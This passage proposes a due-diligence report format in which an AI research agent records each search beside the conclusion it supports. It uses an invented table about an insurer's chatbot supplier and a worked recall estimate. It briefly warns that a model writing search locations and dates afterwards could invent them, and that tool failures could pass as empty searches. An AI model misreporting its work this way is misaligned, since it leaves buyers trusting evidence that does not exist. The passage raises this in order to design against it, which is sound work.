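A due-diligence report could make missing evidence visible by recording each search next to the conclusion drawn from it. For the insurer's chatbot, part of such a report might look like this (the details are invented):

| What the agent sought | Where and when it looked | What it found | What the report can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of the chatbot misleading customers | Web and news searches, December 3, 2026 | Nothing relevant. The supplier's incident log is private | Unknown. The insurer should request the log for the past 12 months |
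| The chatbot's hallucination rate | Supplier's website, December 3, 2026 | "Under 1%", with no test method or date | The supplier claims this rate. The agent found no independent test |
| The model behind the chatbot | Supplier's technical pages, December 3, 2026 | A login page instead of the document | From model memory: the supplier used GPT-4o in 2024. The insurer should confirm the current model |
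| A current security certificate | Certifying body's register, December 3, 2026 | A certificate valid until May 2027 | The supplier holds the certificate. It doesn't cover the accuracy of answers |

The table lists empty searches separately from pages that failed to load, because only an empty search gives any evidence that a record doesn't exist. The software should copy the locations and dates from the agent's log, because a model writing them afterwards could invent them too. The table could still record silent tool failures as empty searches unless the software checks for such failures.

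As in a literature review, the buyer could also estimate the search's recall with a test set of suppliers with known problems. If the agent finds 3 out of 10, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the chance of a problem was 20% before the search, finding nothing would lower it to between 8% and 19%. Even this range is probably too optimistic, because known problems are easier to find than private ones.

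This format has a commercial disadvantage because a consultant who writes "unknown" may look less thorough than one who writes "no issues found" after the same search. A long list of minor gaps can also hide the one that matters. The summary should therefore start with the gaps that could change the decision and name the document that would close each one. The insurer could then make the purchase conditional on seeing the incident log.
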